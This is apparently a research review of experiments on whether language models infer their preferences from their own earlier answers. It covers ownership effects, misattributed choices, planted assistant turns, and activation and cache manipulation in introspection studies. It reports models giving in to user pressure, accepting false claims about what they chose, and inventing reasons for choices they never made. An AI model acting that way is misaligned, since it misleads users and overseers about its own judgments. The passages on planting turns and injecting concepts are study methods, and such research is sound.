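In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as sentient, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry of human dissonance. They also present new data that they believe "invalidate" their critics' evidential claim. Both sides accept that essays move ratings, so further proof of that could not settle the dispute. Evidence for self-inference would have to show that the same essay moves the rating further when the model is its author, or that choice still matters when the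 essay is held fixed. The original choice effect is more direct evidence on this question than the essay effect, but it comes from one model's opinions of one politician.

### An answer from another model

Kumaran and colleagues directly tested whether the credited author matters, using factual questions about cities' latitudes. Seeing its first answer made Gemma 3 12B more likely to keep it, but not when the researchers credited that answer to another model.

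Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma each of 2,000 questions in 36 versions of their main experiment. The versions showed or hid Gemma's first answer, gave agreeing advice, opposing advice or none, and described the adviser as 50 to 100 per cent accurate. When the first answer was visible, it appeared in an earlier turn labelled as the model's, and the user's next message called it "your original answer". The main experiment therefore combined a role label with a statement about authorship.

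The effect is easiest to see without advice, because Gemma received no new information about the city. In those trials, it never changed an answer it could see, and its average confidence in that answer was 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its initial confidence justified. When the answer was hidden, the excess was 0.001. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0 per cent of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent if it was visible, a difference of about 2.2 in log-odds.

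Gemma gave extra weight to its own earlier answer and apparently none to the other model's, which is the reverse of what sound reasoning would produce. Its earlier answer reflects knowledge it still has, so treating that answer as further evidence counts the same knowledge twice. The other model's answer is at least a second opinion, even if its accuracy is unknown.

Moral dilemmas are closer to preferences than questions about latitude are, because people can defend more than one answer to them.

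### Telling a model what it previously answered

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers read the probability of each number directly for seven of the models and estimated the probabilities from 20 replies for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

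Wang and Koch then presented each dilemma again with a line naming one of the six positions the model had not favoured. The line described this position as the previous answer given by the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it now gave that position's number a higher probability than its usual answer. The table shows how often this happened in the three older models.

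| Supposed source of the answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 91% | 80% | 100% |
| The user | 44% | 61% | 100% |
| Another AI | 17% | 49% | 61% |

The line contained a position and no arguments, so better arguments can't explain the differences. Compliance may explain why GPT-4o followed the user more often than it followed another AI. But GPT-4o adopted the answer attributed to itself about twice as often as the one attributed to the user, which deference to the user's opinion does not predict. The model could still have taken the reminder as a hint that the user expected it to be consistent. This would be less of a problem if the user said that a change of mind would be equally welcome.

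The effect was weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max, Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt reminded these models of their supposed previous answer, they adopted it between 12 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 42 per cent (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time. All five still adopted it more often than an answer attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

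The older and newer models overlap somewhat, since the gap is 27 points in the newer Qwen-3.7-Max and 31 points in the older DeepSeek model. Wang and Koch suggest that the weaker effect in newer models fits with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but they did not compare versions of one model with and without such training. They also note that the newer models in their sample tend to be more capable, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of ability.

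### The word "your"

The reminder began "Note that your previous answer was", so it differed from a neutral line in the words "Note that" as well as in attributing the answer to the model. Wang and Koch therefore tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 of the dilemmas with four models. Across these models, removing "your" significantly reduced adoption, and adding it to a neutral line significantly increased adoption. Removing "Note that" while keeping "your" had no significant effect overall. They conclude that the word "your" produces the attribution effect.

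The results for GPT-4o are less clear. It adopted the planted position 80.6 per cent of the time when the line contained both "Note that" and "your", 24.2 per cent with "your" alone, 13.3 per cent with "Note that" alone, and 10.8 per cent with neither. Removing "Note that" therefore eliminated most of the effect, although those words add nothing about what GPT-4o's past answer was. They should matter little if the model were simply inferring its view from that answer. This supports the warning by Cummins and colleagues about arbitrary sensitivity to wording, and GPT-4o is also the model tested with the Putin essays.

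Qwen-3.7-Max fits the simpler account better. It adopted the position 32.5 per cent of the time with both elements, 35.8 per cent with "your" alone and 10.0 per cent with neither. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four versions. An average across the four models describes none of them well, so a study of ownership should report each model separately and use several wordings for each author.

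### Whether an adopted answer lasts

Wang and Koch also tested whether models would still favour an adopted position when given a counterargument. In a separate request, they repeated the planted line and added an argument for the model's usual answer. GPT-4o still favoured the planted position in 26 per cent of the cases where it had adopted it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47 per cent and Qwen-2.5 in 86 per cent.

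The supposed author made almost no difference to these rates. For GPT-4o, they were all about 24 per cent, within a percentage point of one another. Wang and Koch conclude that attribution affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

However, that comparison involves different sets of cases. GPT-4o adopted its own supposed answer in nearly every trial, including those where its usual answer was presumably firm. It adopted another AI's answer in only 17 per cent of trials, probably those where its usual answer was easiest to change. The answers it adopted in those trials should be easier to maintain, so ownership may have an effect even though the rates are equal.

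Counting all trials avoids this problem. GPT-4o adopted and maintained about 22 per cent of the positions attributed to it (24 per cent of 91 per cent), compared with about 4 per cent of those attributed to another AI. By this measure, the supposed author still made a large difference after the counterargument.

### Arguments from an earlier session

The author also matters when the text contains an argument rather than a bare number. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models read the same counterargument to an answer, either with no author given or with a statement that the model had produced the argument itself in an earlier session on the same question. Attributing the argument to the model made all seven change their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

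In this experiment, the models abandoned an answer more readily when the argument against it was presented as their own. A model that mainly tended to keep its current answer would resist a counterargument whoever wrote it. The result fits self-inference, but a model might also treat an argument it wrote earlier as carefully reasoned and therefore more likely to be right.

The comparison has no condition with another named author. Some of the 7.1 points could come from naming any source, since an argument of unknown origin may seem less reliable. Crediting the argument to another model in an earlier session would show how much of the effect depends on the argument being the model's own.

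### A higher rating for the same answer

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models a proposed answer and attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. The prompts they compared had to be identical, down to the spaces, except for the line about the source.

Models rated an answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed the answer to them rather than to another model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.058 to 0.157). This gap is the average across 40 model versions at a temperature of 0.7, and it was almost the same at a temperature of zero.

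Models rated answers labeled as their own 0.058 points higher than anonymous ones, and those labeled as another model's 0.047 points lower. The intervals around both figures are wide, and the second includes zero. Still, about half of the gap between the two labels may come from models marking down another model's work. Without the anonymous answers, the whole gap would look like an effect of ownership.

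The higher rating did not make models more reluctant to correct mistakes. In 34 versions, they corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparisons, whoever its supposed author was. But because scores were perfect under both labels, these questions could not reveal a difference. Harder questions, on which models miss some errors, would be a better test.

Satla and Nagaraj's ownership effect of 0.105 points is hard to compare with the gap of 74 percentage points that Wang and Koch found in GPT-4o. Satla and Nagaraj asked how reliable an answer was, which the model can often check, while Wang and Koch asked for a moral judgment. A small shift in a rating also may not change which option the model chooses. In a preference study, it would be most likely to change the choice when the model rates the options almost equally, so the researcher should record both the rating and the choice.

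Models also tend to be more lenient when they rate work they have just produced, as *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes.

### Role labels and stated authors

Wang and Koch, Satla and Nagaraj, and *Who Flips?* all changed a statement in the prompt about who produced a position or argument. Cummins and colleagues instead changed the essay's role label in two of their three studies, by putting the essay in either the model's reply or the user's message. A model may respond to one of these changes but not the other.

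Training teaches a chat model to write the turns labeled as the assistant's, but the model can treat a statement about who wrote a text as unreliable. If a user starts a new conversation by telling the model what it answered before, that statement is the model's only evidence that it gave the answer.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports evidence that some models keep track of the role label internally. Their activations mark their own messages as different from text by the user or the system. When the researchers added this mark to a user's message, the models claimed that message as their own. Twelve other models had no such mark, so moving a passage between turns may be a weaker manipulation for them. These findings contradict the general claim that models do not distinguish their own text from the user's, but they don't show whether GPT-4o does. OpenAI has not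 released its weights, so outside researchers can't inspect its activations.

The difference between labels and statements also affects how to read the weaker results for newer models. These models may infer less from their past answers, or they may be less ready to believe a user who tells them what those answers were. The second explanation is plausible because, in Huang and Zhang's study, GPT-6 Astra almost never abandoned its own real verdict when that verdict appeared in an earlier turn. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would present the same position to one model both as its own earlier turn and as a user's statement of what it had answered.

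An experimenter can vary the label and the statement independently. The table continues the invented example of a model that picks its usual option 80 per cent of the time in fresh conversations. It shows how often the model still picks that option after reading a passage against it, with log-odds in brackets.

| Where the passage appears | User says someone else wrote it | User says the model wrote it |
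|---|---|---|
| In a user message | 70% (0.85) | 60% (0.41) |
| In an assistant turn | 62% (0.49) | 45% (−0.20) |

Compared with the user message by someone else, changing only the label lowers the log-odds by 0.36, and changing only the statement lowers them by 0.44. Changing both lowers them by 1.05, which is 0.25 more than the sum of the two separate effects. A study that changed only one of them would find less than half of the full ownership effect.

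Telling the model that someone else wrote the earlier assistant turn is especially useful for separating two explanations of that turn's effect. If the model merely continues the pattern of the earlier text, the change of author should make little difference. If it infers its preference from that text, the effect should shrink, because another writer's opinion reveals little about its own. In the example, changing the author removes 0.69 of the 1.05 effect. The nearest existing result is Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma stopped favouring an answer credited to another model, but that result concerns facts, not preferences.

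Telling the model that someone else wrote its reply may also suggest that the user dislikes the reply, so the user should give a neutral reason, such as a technical fault that inserted text from another conversation. The experimenter can check the effect of this message alone by including it in a conversation where the inserted text is unrelated to the choice.

Moving the passage from the assistant's turn to the user's can change the rest of the conversation. In the usual version, the user asks for an essay and the assistant writes it. If the user supplies the essay instead, the conversation loses the request and any hint it gave about what the user wants. The experimenter can keep the request in both versions and have the assistant in one version reply by asking the user to paste in a passage. The final question should also come equally soon after the passage in both versions, since the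 model may give more weight to recent text.

Finally, the experimenter needs to check whether the model accepted the change of author. As with planted turns, the experimenter can use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model who wrote the words. If the model still names the original author, a lack of difference between the conditions is not evidence against self-inference. Even naming the new author is only partial evidence that the model accepted the change, because it may be repeating what the user told it without using that information when it chooses.

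## Telling the model it chose the other option

An experimenter can also tell a model that it chose the option it rejected, as psychologists did to people by using a card trick to swap photographs. Two different experiments on language models are called "choice blindness". In one, the user misdescribes the model's choice while the real choice is still in the conversation. In the other, the experimenter rewrites the conversation to show the opposite choice.

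Whether the experimenter edits the model's earlier turn matters because a model can reread its conversation. Suppose it chose mountains over beaches, and the user replies as if it had chosen beaches. If the model's earlier turn still says "mountains", the model can look this up and correct the user, even if it has no preference about holidays. If the experimenter has changed the turn to "beaches", the model can't look up its original choice, so if it still goes back to mountains, something else must explain why.

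### Misdescribing a choice that is still in view

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told fifteen models from eight companies that they had made choices they hadn't. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset, chose the better reply in each pair and gave its reasons. In the misattribution condition, the user calmly named the reply the model had rejected ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made it stronger. In the control condition, the user did the same with the reply the model had chosen. In the pressure condition, the user correctly named the model's choice but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation in all three conditions.

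Nine models accepted the misattribution in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. When the user pressed the models to change their choices, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4 per cent. This median excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because, through a coding error, the user also misdescribed their choices.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply accepted the user's claim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 95.8 per cent of the misattribution trials. The two judges disagreed on the other 4.2 per cent, which is about as often as some of the models accepted a misattribution, so the difference between acceptance rates of 1.5 and 4.1 per cent may not be real.

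The low and high rates also measure different things. The low rates measure how often models agree with a false statement about the conversation, and the high rates measure how often they change their verdict on the two replies under pressure. Wu concludes that models give in because they comply, not because they can't find their earlier choice. The results support this, since the same models usually found that choice when the user misdescribed it.

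The results provide little evidence about whether the models have stored preferences. A model with no preference could reject every misattribution by reading its first answer, and a model with a firm preference could give in to the user but make its first choice again when asked neutrally. Wu didn't ask the models to choose again under neutral conditions or measure how often they made the same choice in fresh conversations.

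Wu reports that models accepted a misattribution more often when their preference was weak, but it counts a preference as weak if the model chose the reply that the dataset's human raters rejected. People often disagree about these pairs of replies, and participants in another of Wu's experiments matched the dataset's labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. A model can firmly prefer a reply that the raters rejected, so a study of preference strength should use the model's own baseline.

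That other experiment tested 50 people, who missed 91 per cent of 200 swaps. They couldn't check what they had chosen, because the page that asked for their reasons showed only the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The result therefore doesn't show that models know their own choices better than people do. The people did remember something of the reply they had chosen, since 34.5 per cent of their explanations drew on it, whereas a model has no such memory once the experimenter has rewritten the record.

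### When the record is a single letter

Wu also ran a version in which the model's first answer was a letter without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 per cent of misattributions in this version, up from 1.5 per cent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models rejected nearly all misattributions whether or not the conversation included their reasons.

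According to Wu, some models detect the misattribution by matching it against their earlier text, while the six robust models reread the original replies. But the letter each model had chosen was still in the conversation, so the six models may have only compared it with the letter the user named.

DeepSeek-R1 had the same letter available, so a missing record can't explain its errors. It may have overlooked the letter, or seen it and deferred to the user. Deferring is easier when the earlier answer is one letter than when it is a paragraph of arguments the model would have to contradict. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, which reply it had chosen. If it names the right one there but accepts the user's version in the original, it is deferring.

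### A secret choice that the model had not made

Both kinds of swap assume that the model made a choice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested what happens when a model only appears to have made one. He gave ten numbered options to two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and told each to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Later he asked each model which option it had chosen.

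The answers were spread across the ten options. Every run had the same text up to the later question, so the model was in the same internal state each time. That state can't have contained a choice of 3 in one run and 7 in another, so the difference appeared only when the model generated its answer.

In a comparison condition, the conversation stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave option 8 about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the content of the chosen option instead of its number, both models gave it correctly in all 160 cases. When he had a model generate a choice at random and kept that choice in the conversation, the model favoured it in about 99 per cent of runs. The models could therefore retain a choice reliably, but only after it had entered their context.

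The models' explanations also matched whichever option the conversation presented as their choice. They repeated the reason for the choice if the conversation had included one, and otherwise gave a reason that fitted the option. That reason could not have led to the choice, because the models had not yet made it.

These results do not rule out a preference that every run shares. A model asked to choose an animal in secret might well name the octopus afterwards in most runs, because its weights make that answer likely. It would then be reporting a stored preference but not an earlier choice. A model that reasons before it replies might also write down an option in its reasoning, which would be a real choice if that text remained available to it in later turns.

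Shkolnikov also points out that random sampling can produce an answer to which the model assigns a lower probability. This complicates any swap that relies on a single first choice. Suppose a model chooses mountains in 60 per cent of conversations but chose beaches in this one. If the experimenter tells it that it chose mountains, the statement is false about this conversation but matches what the model chooses most often. If the model agrees, it may just be giving its usual answer.

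### Whether stated reasons affect the choice

People in choice-blindness experiments give convincing reasons for choices they never made, and Shkolnikov's models did something similar. A stated reason may still correspond to something that affects the choice. Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* He gave small open models a factual question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again.

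In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original answer.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 387 such questions with four candidates each. In 25 cases, the model chose the rejected candidate after the relevant sentence but not after the irrelevant one, and in seven cases the reverse happened. The odds ratio of 3.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26) remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons. But the net difference was only 18 cases, or about 5 percentage points, and most choices stayed the same regardless of the stated reason.

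The effect was also not very robust. Three other models showed it in 10 cases against 6, which could be chance. The first three models showed it in 32 cases against 15 when choosing among six candidates, but this was not significant after correction. Rastogi designed the study mainly to test whether the same fact would also help a candidate the model had not mentioned, as it should if the model were applying a general criterion. With four candidates, the result pointed that way but was not significant after correction. With six, it was significant, but only because of one model.

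The clearest result did not depend on the reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence drew the choice to the rejected candidate but not to an unmentioned one in 36 cases, and did the reverse in nine. The candidate a model names as rejected is often its second choice, so almost any disturbance may tip the decision. Comparing a relevant and an irrelevant sentence in the same profile avoids this problem, but the relevant sentences also read more naturally. In the one-third of cases where the two sentences were closest in naturalness, the effect was smaller and no longer significant.

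Some of the reasons were wrong. In about 32 per cent of specific complaints, the model said the profile lacked a fact that it contained.

Rastogi asked the second question in a fresh prompt, without the model's earlier choice or reasons, so neither a tendency to stay consistent nor self-inference can explain the switches. The test shows whether the named fact can affect a new decision, but not whether its absence caused the first one.

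A swap study could use the same method to test the reasons a model gives for a choice it didn't make. Suppose the record falsely shows that the model chose beaches, and the model explains that mountains are too cold. In fresh conversations, the experimenter describes the mountains as warm and checks whether the model chooses them more often. If reasons given after a false record predict new choices as accurately as reasons given after a true one, the model may be drawing on real preferences even when it explains a choice it didn't make. If only the reasons for real choices predict new ones, the model probably made up the others to fit the record.

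The first version of Rastogi's software got the model's choice wrong in 17.1 per cent of the replies he could check, recording the candidate that the model had just rejected. Replies to a swap also usually mention both options, so experimenters should ask for the final choice in a fixed format.

### How a choice can appear to change a preference

To test whether a swap changes how much the model likes each option, an experimenter could ask for ratings, let the model choose, apply the swap and ask for ratings again. Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* why the human version of this method, without the swap, can indicate a change where none occurred.

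Suppose a model rates two holidays, and each rating is equally likely to be one point above or one point below the model's true liking. It rates both 7. If likings of 6 and 8 were equally common beforehand, each holiday's true liking is equally likely to be 6 or 8. The model then chooses the holiday it truly likes more, or picks at random if it likes them equally.

| True liking of first and second holiday | True liking of the chosen holiday | True liking of the rejected holiday |
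|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

If the model rates the holidays again, the new ratings will average 7.5 for the chosen one and 6.5 for the rejected one. The first ratings were equal, and the model's liking for each holiday has not changed since. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed.

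The same mistake can occur when the second measurement is a choice. Chen and Risen describe a study in which four-year-olds chose between two items they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected item and a third. The study's researchers expected children whose preferences had not changed to choose the rejected item half the time, and took the actual figure of 37 per cent as evidence that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child chooses an apple over a banana and the third item is a cherry, the child probably has one of three rankings: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; or cherry, apple, banana. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of these, so children with fixed preferences should choose the rejected item about 33 per cent of the time.

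*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports 10,000 simulations of the rating version with fixed preferences. The gap appeared after hard choices between similarly rated items and almost vanished after easy ones, where the first ratings had already shown which item was better. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so a larger gap after hard choices isn't by itself evidence of dissonance when researchers compare hard and easy choices, as Matyas and colleagues did with simulated participants.

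To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had some people rank a set of art prints twice before choosing between two of them. From the first ranking to the second, the print they would later choose and the one they would reject moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. For people who chose after the first ranking but before the second, the average was 2.20, which was not significantly different. In a second experiment, with a more consequential choice, the averages were 0.94 and 1.94 respectively (p = 0.06). Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that controlled for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. Choosing probably changes people's preferences, but by much less than psychologists had thought.

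Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that the usual method produces this gap even when preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, though the result holds under narrower conditions. The holiday example doesn't depend on the proof, but whether the artefact appears in a real study, and how large it is, depends on how the study's ratings and choices vary.

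### Assigning the choice at random

The artefact disappears if the recorded choice is unrelated to the model's preferences. If a coin toss decides which holiday is recorded as chosen, both holidays have an average true liking of 7, so any gap in the later ratings must come from the record, apart from chance. Suppose being recorded as chosen adds 0.4 points to the gap. Random assignment would then give an average gap of 0.4, while the usual method would give 1.4.

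A swap that always reverses the model's own choice has the opposite problem. The holiday named in the record is the one the model rejected, so the model's true liking for it averages 6.5, against 7.5 for the holiday it chose. If the false record moved the ratings one point in favour of the named holiday, the two would average the same, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the swap had no effect.

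Reversing the recorded choice in a random half of trials separates the record's effect from the model's existing preference. If the model already preferred its first choice by 1 point and the record shifted that lead by 0.4, the lead would be 1.4 points with a true record and 0.6 with a false one. The effect is half the difference between the two leads. Johansson and colleagues made a similar comparison when they reversed some of the choices people had made between faces and left other choices unchanged.

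With a model, the experimenter doesn't need a real first choice. Once the experimenter rewrites the record, the model has no access to its original choice, so the experimenter can write either option into the earlier turn at random. A rewritten swap is therefore a kind of planted turn, and the objections to planted turns apply to it.

### A stronger swap

A better swap experiment would first measure how often the model chooses each option in fresh conversations, with the options shown in both orders. It would include strong and weak preferences. For example, the model might choose its preferred option about 95 per cent of the time for one group of items and about 60 per cent for another. The experimenter would then write an earlier assistant turn that names one of the two options at random. This turn should state only the choice, because arguments or an unfamiliar style could help the model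 recognise that it didn't write it. The experimenter should also remove any saved reasoning, since it may mention the real choice.

The user acknowledges the recorded choice in the same neutral words, whichever option was recorded. In half of the conversations, the user also asks for reasons. Asking for reasons made the human experiments striking, but it leads the model to write arguments for the recorded option, which may then shift its later answers toward that option. Comparing the two halves shows how much of any shift depends on those arguments.

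After a few unrelated turns, the user asks the model to choose again. The question should reverse the order of the options, use new labels and not mention the earlier choice. The user can add that either answer is fine. Wu's follow-up instead asked what made the wrong reply stronger, so a model could only play along or correct the user.

The last part is an observer control, in which the model sees the same record but is told that another model made the choice. One version of the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues provides a template. It credited Gemma's first answer to another model "of similar size in billions of parameters". Stating a similar size matters because a model may reasonably give less weight to an adviser that sounds weaker than itself.

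The table gives invented results for one strong and one weak item. Each figure is how often the model picks its usual option in the final question, with log-odds in brackets.

| Record | Strong item (baseline 95%) | Weak item (baseline 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model itself chose the usual option | 98% (3.74) | 77% (1.21) |
| Model itself chose the other option | 90% (2.14) | 40% (−0.39) |
| Another model chose the usual option | 96% (3.24) | 67% (0.71) |
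| Another model chose the other option | 93% (2.64) | 53% (0.11) |

For both items, the record moves the log-odds by 0.8 in either direction when it names the model as the chooser and by 0.3 when it names another model. Mentioning an option accounts for 0.3, and attributing the choice to the model accounts for the other 0.5. The stored preference still affects the answers to both items, because the model picks its usual option much more often on the strong item than on the weak one, whichever option the record names. On the weak item, a false record makes the other option the more common answer.

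Bem's theory predicts a larger ownership effect for the weak item, but in the table the effect is the same size for both items. This fits a general habit of consistency at least as well as it fits Bem's theory. Compliance should have little influence, because the user gives no sign of wanting either option.

Measuring differences between strong and weak items takes many replies. With 200 replies for each figure in the table, the 0.8 effect would have a standard error of about 0.11 for the weak item and 0.26 for the strong one. The strong item would need between five and six times as many replies to reach the same precision.

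Published studies have used parts of this design, but none has used all of it. Huang and Zhang planted bare verdicts on moral questions and found that models returned to their usual verdict much less often, but they had no observer control. Kumaran and colleagues rewrote Gemma's recorded answer only for questions about even numbers, whose answers Gemma could work out again.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for why a model favours its recorded answer, which is that the answer is written in the conversation while the knowledge needed to answer afresh has to come from the weights. They listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything Gemma needed was in its context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2 per cent of cases) than when it couldn't (33.2 per cent), and the difference was about as large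 as with real cities. We can't be sure that the same holds for preferences, because an experiment that listed them in the prompt would no longer test what is stored in the weights.

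## Keeping the transcript fixed and changing the internal state

The designs described so far change the text a model reads. An experimenter with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text, can change those instead and keep the conversation fixed. If the model describes itself differently in two sets of runs that have the same text but different activations, it can't be inferring its answer from the text alone. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this reasoning to rule out the visible text as a route from the experimenter's change to the model's report. Ordinary runs can't provide this comparison because the same text always produces the same internal state.

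Text that the model writes after the change can also reveal the change to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to represent amphitheatres, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered no, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", noticed the strange word and changed its answer to yes. It had learned about its state by reading its own reply, which is close to self-inference. Lindsey therefore counted a detection only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept.

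### Injected concepts and cached states

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token has a list of activations. To inject a concept, the experimenter first needs a pattern of activations that represents it. Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, for example, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a concept vector, which the experimenter adds at a chosen layer:

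h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. A weak injection may have no effect, while a very strong one makes the model produce nonsense.

The experimenter can also change what the model retrieves from earlier in the conversation. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they receive. The software caches keys and values to avoid recomputing them. An experimenter can overwrite part of this cache, or inject a concept while the model is filling it and then stop the injection.

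Outside researchers can use both methods only on open models, so the results for Claude come from Anthropic.

### Making a model claim a planted word

In Lindsey's prefill experiment, the user shows the model a sentence, such as one about a loudly ticking clock, and asks what word it thinks of. Lindsey writes the model's reply, a single random word such as "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Opus 4.1 typically says it was an accident.

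In the main condition, Lindsey injected the vector for the planted word while the model was processing the sentence, before it reached the reply. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but the model disowned the word less often. It sometimes said that it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of it. When the word was "bread", the reason was so odd that the model retracted its claim.

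Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. Injecting the word's own vector in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the model significantly reduced the share of replies that disowned it. Lindsey also injected the vector for an unrelated word to control for the disturbance itself. The share was lower with the matching vector than with the unrelated vector or no injection, and the reduction was larger in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 than in other Claude models.

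Another control injected the matching vector after the planted word, while the model was processing the user's follow-up question. This did not produce a similar reduction. If the injection merely made the model more likely to say yes, or kept the concept of bread active while it answered, injecting during the question should have had a similar effect.

The model's answer must have depended partly on its internal state before the planted word. The transcript and the user's question were the same in every condition, so neither self-inference from the transcript nor compliance can explain the difference.

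It is less clear that the model was remembering an intention. Injecting the concept of bread into the sentence about the clock may have changed what the sentence suggested to the model. Looking back, the model could then have worked out afresh that "bread" was a reasonable reply. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence. This checks that the injection had not overwritten the words, but not that they still had the same associations. Lindsey notes a range of possibilities between recalculating an answer and looking up an earlier intention.

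Under either explanation, the result complicates experiments with planted turns. Rewriting an assistant turn may not remove the intended answer from the model's internal state, because the model still processes the user's question first and may form its usual answer then. This could be one reason Opus 4.5 sometimes went back to its usual choice, although the detection rates reported by Wang and colleagues don't establish whether it had compared the planted turn with an intended answer.

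### Swapping the state behind the user's question

*From Simulation to Enaction* provides evidence that models settle on a topic before they write their first word. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, a sport, a philosopher and five other kinds of thing, 50 times each. The version trained as an assistant was much more consistent in its choices than the version without that training.

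They then told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had written the start of its answer. It had to answer a question and say whether someone had done so. Each open request, such as "Think of a food", had a specific counterpart of the same length, such as "Describe haggis".

Suppose the model freely wrote about pizza and correctly said that its answer was its own. When the researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those from the request about haggis, the model said that someone else had started its answer. They got this result for all eight kinds of thing with at least one timing of the swap, and for five of them when the swap began with the first token of the answer.

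The swap also worked in reverse. The researchers planted an opening such as "Haggis is" after the open request, using the five kinds of thing for which the model reliably detected a planted opening. Before the swap, the model assigned a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict that its answer had one. After they swapped in the internal states from the haggis request or its equivalent, that probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

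The researchers could make the swap after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to analyse that answer. The answer and the states computed while writing it stayed the same, so the model must have read the user's message again when it produced its verdict. The researchers conclude that the model compared the answer with an intention stored at the user's message.

A simpler explanation is that the model can read the user's message only through the cached states, so replacing them also replaces the question it receives. An essay on pizza is a strange response to a request to describe haggis, and an outside reader who saw both would also suspect tampering. The transcript is therefore arguably not fixed for the model, even though the experimenter hasn't changed the text. A stricter test would swap the states at only some layers and check that the model could still repeat the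 original request.

The study also found that a planted opening on an unexpected topic made Llama less certain about the words that followed. This uncertainty depended partly on an internal measure of surprise. Swapping only the part of the state related to surprise and uncertainty did not change Llama's verdict about tampering, but swapping the rest changed it as much as the full swap did. A planted turn can therefore affect a model's later text through a different mechanism from the one the model uses to report the planting.

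### Removing the injection before asking

An injection that continues while the model answers may influence its words directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this by injecting a concept into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first user message and a fixed assistant reply. They then removed the injection, so any remaining trace of the concept had to come from the cache. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message and measured the probability that it would say yes.

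When the researchers gave the model only a plain explanation of the experiment, the probability that it answered yes was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The document mostly increased yes answers when there was an injection to detect, rather than making the model say yes to everything.

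Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect on answers to the question about injection. Injecting the concept vector hardly changed answers to obvious questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, but it changed answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection, so part of the effect may come from making the model's answers less certain.

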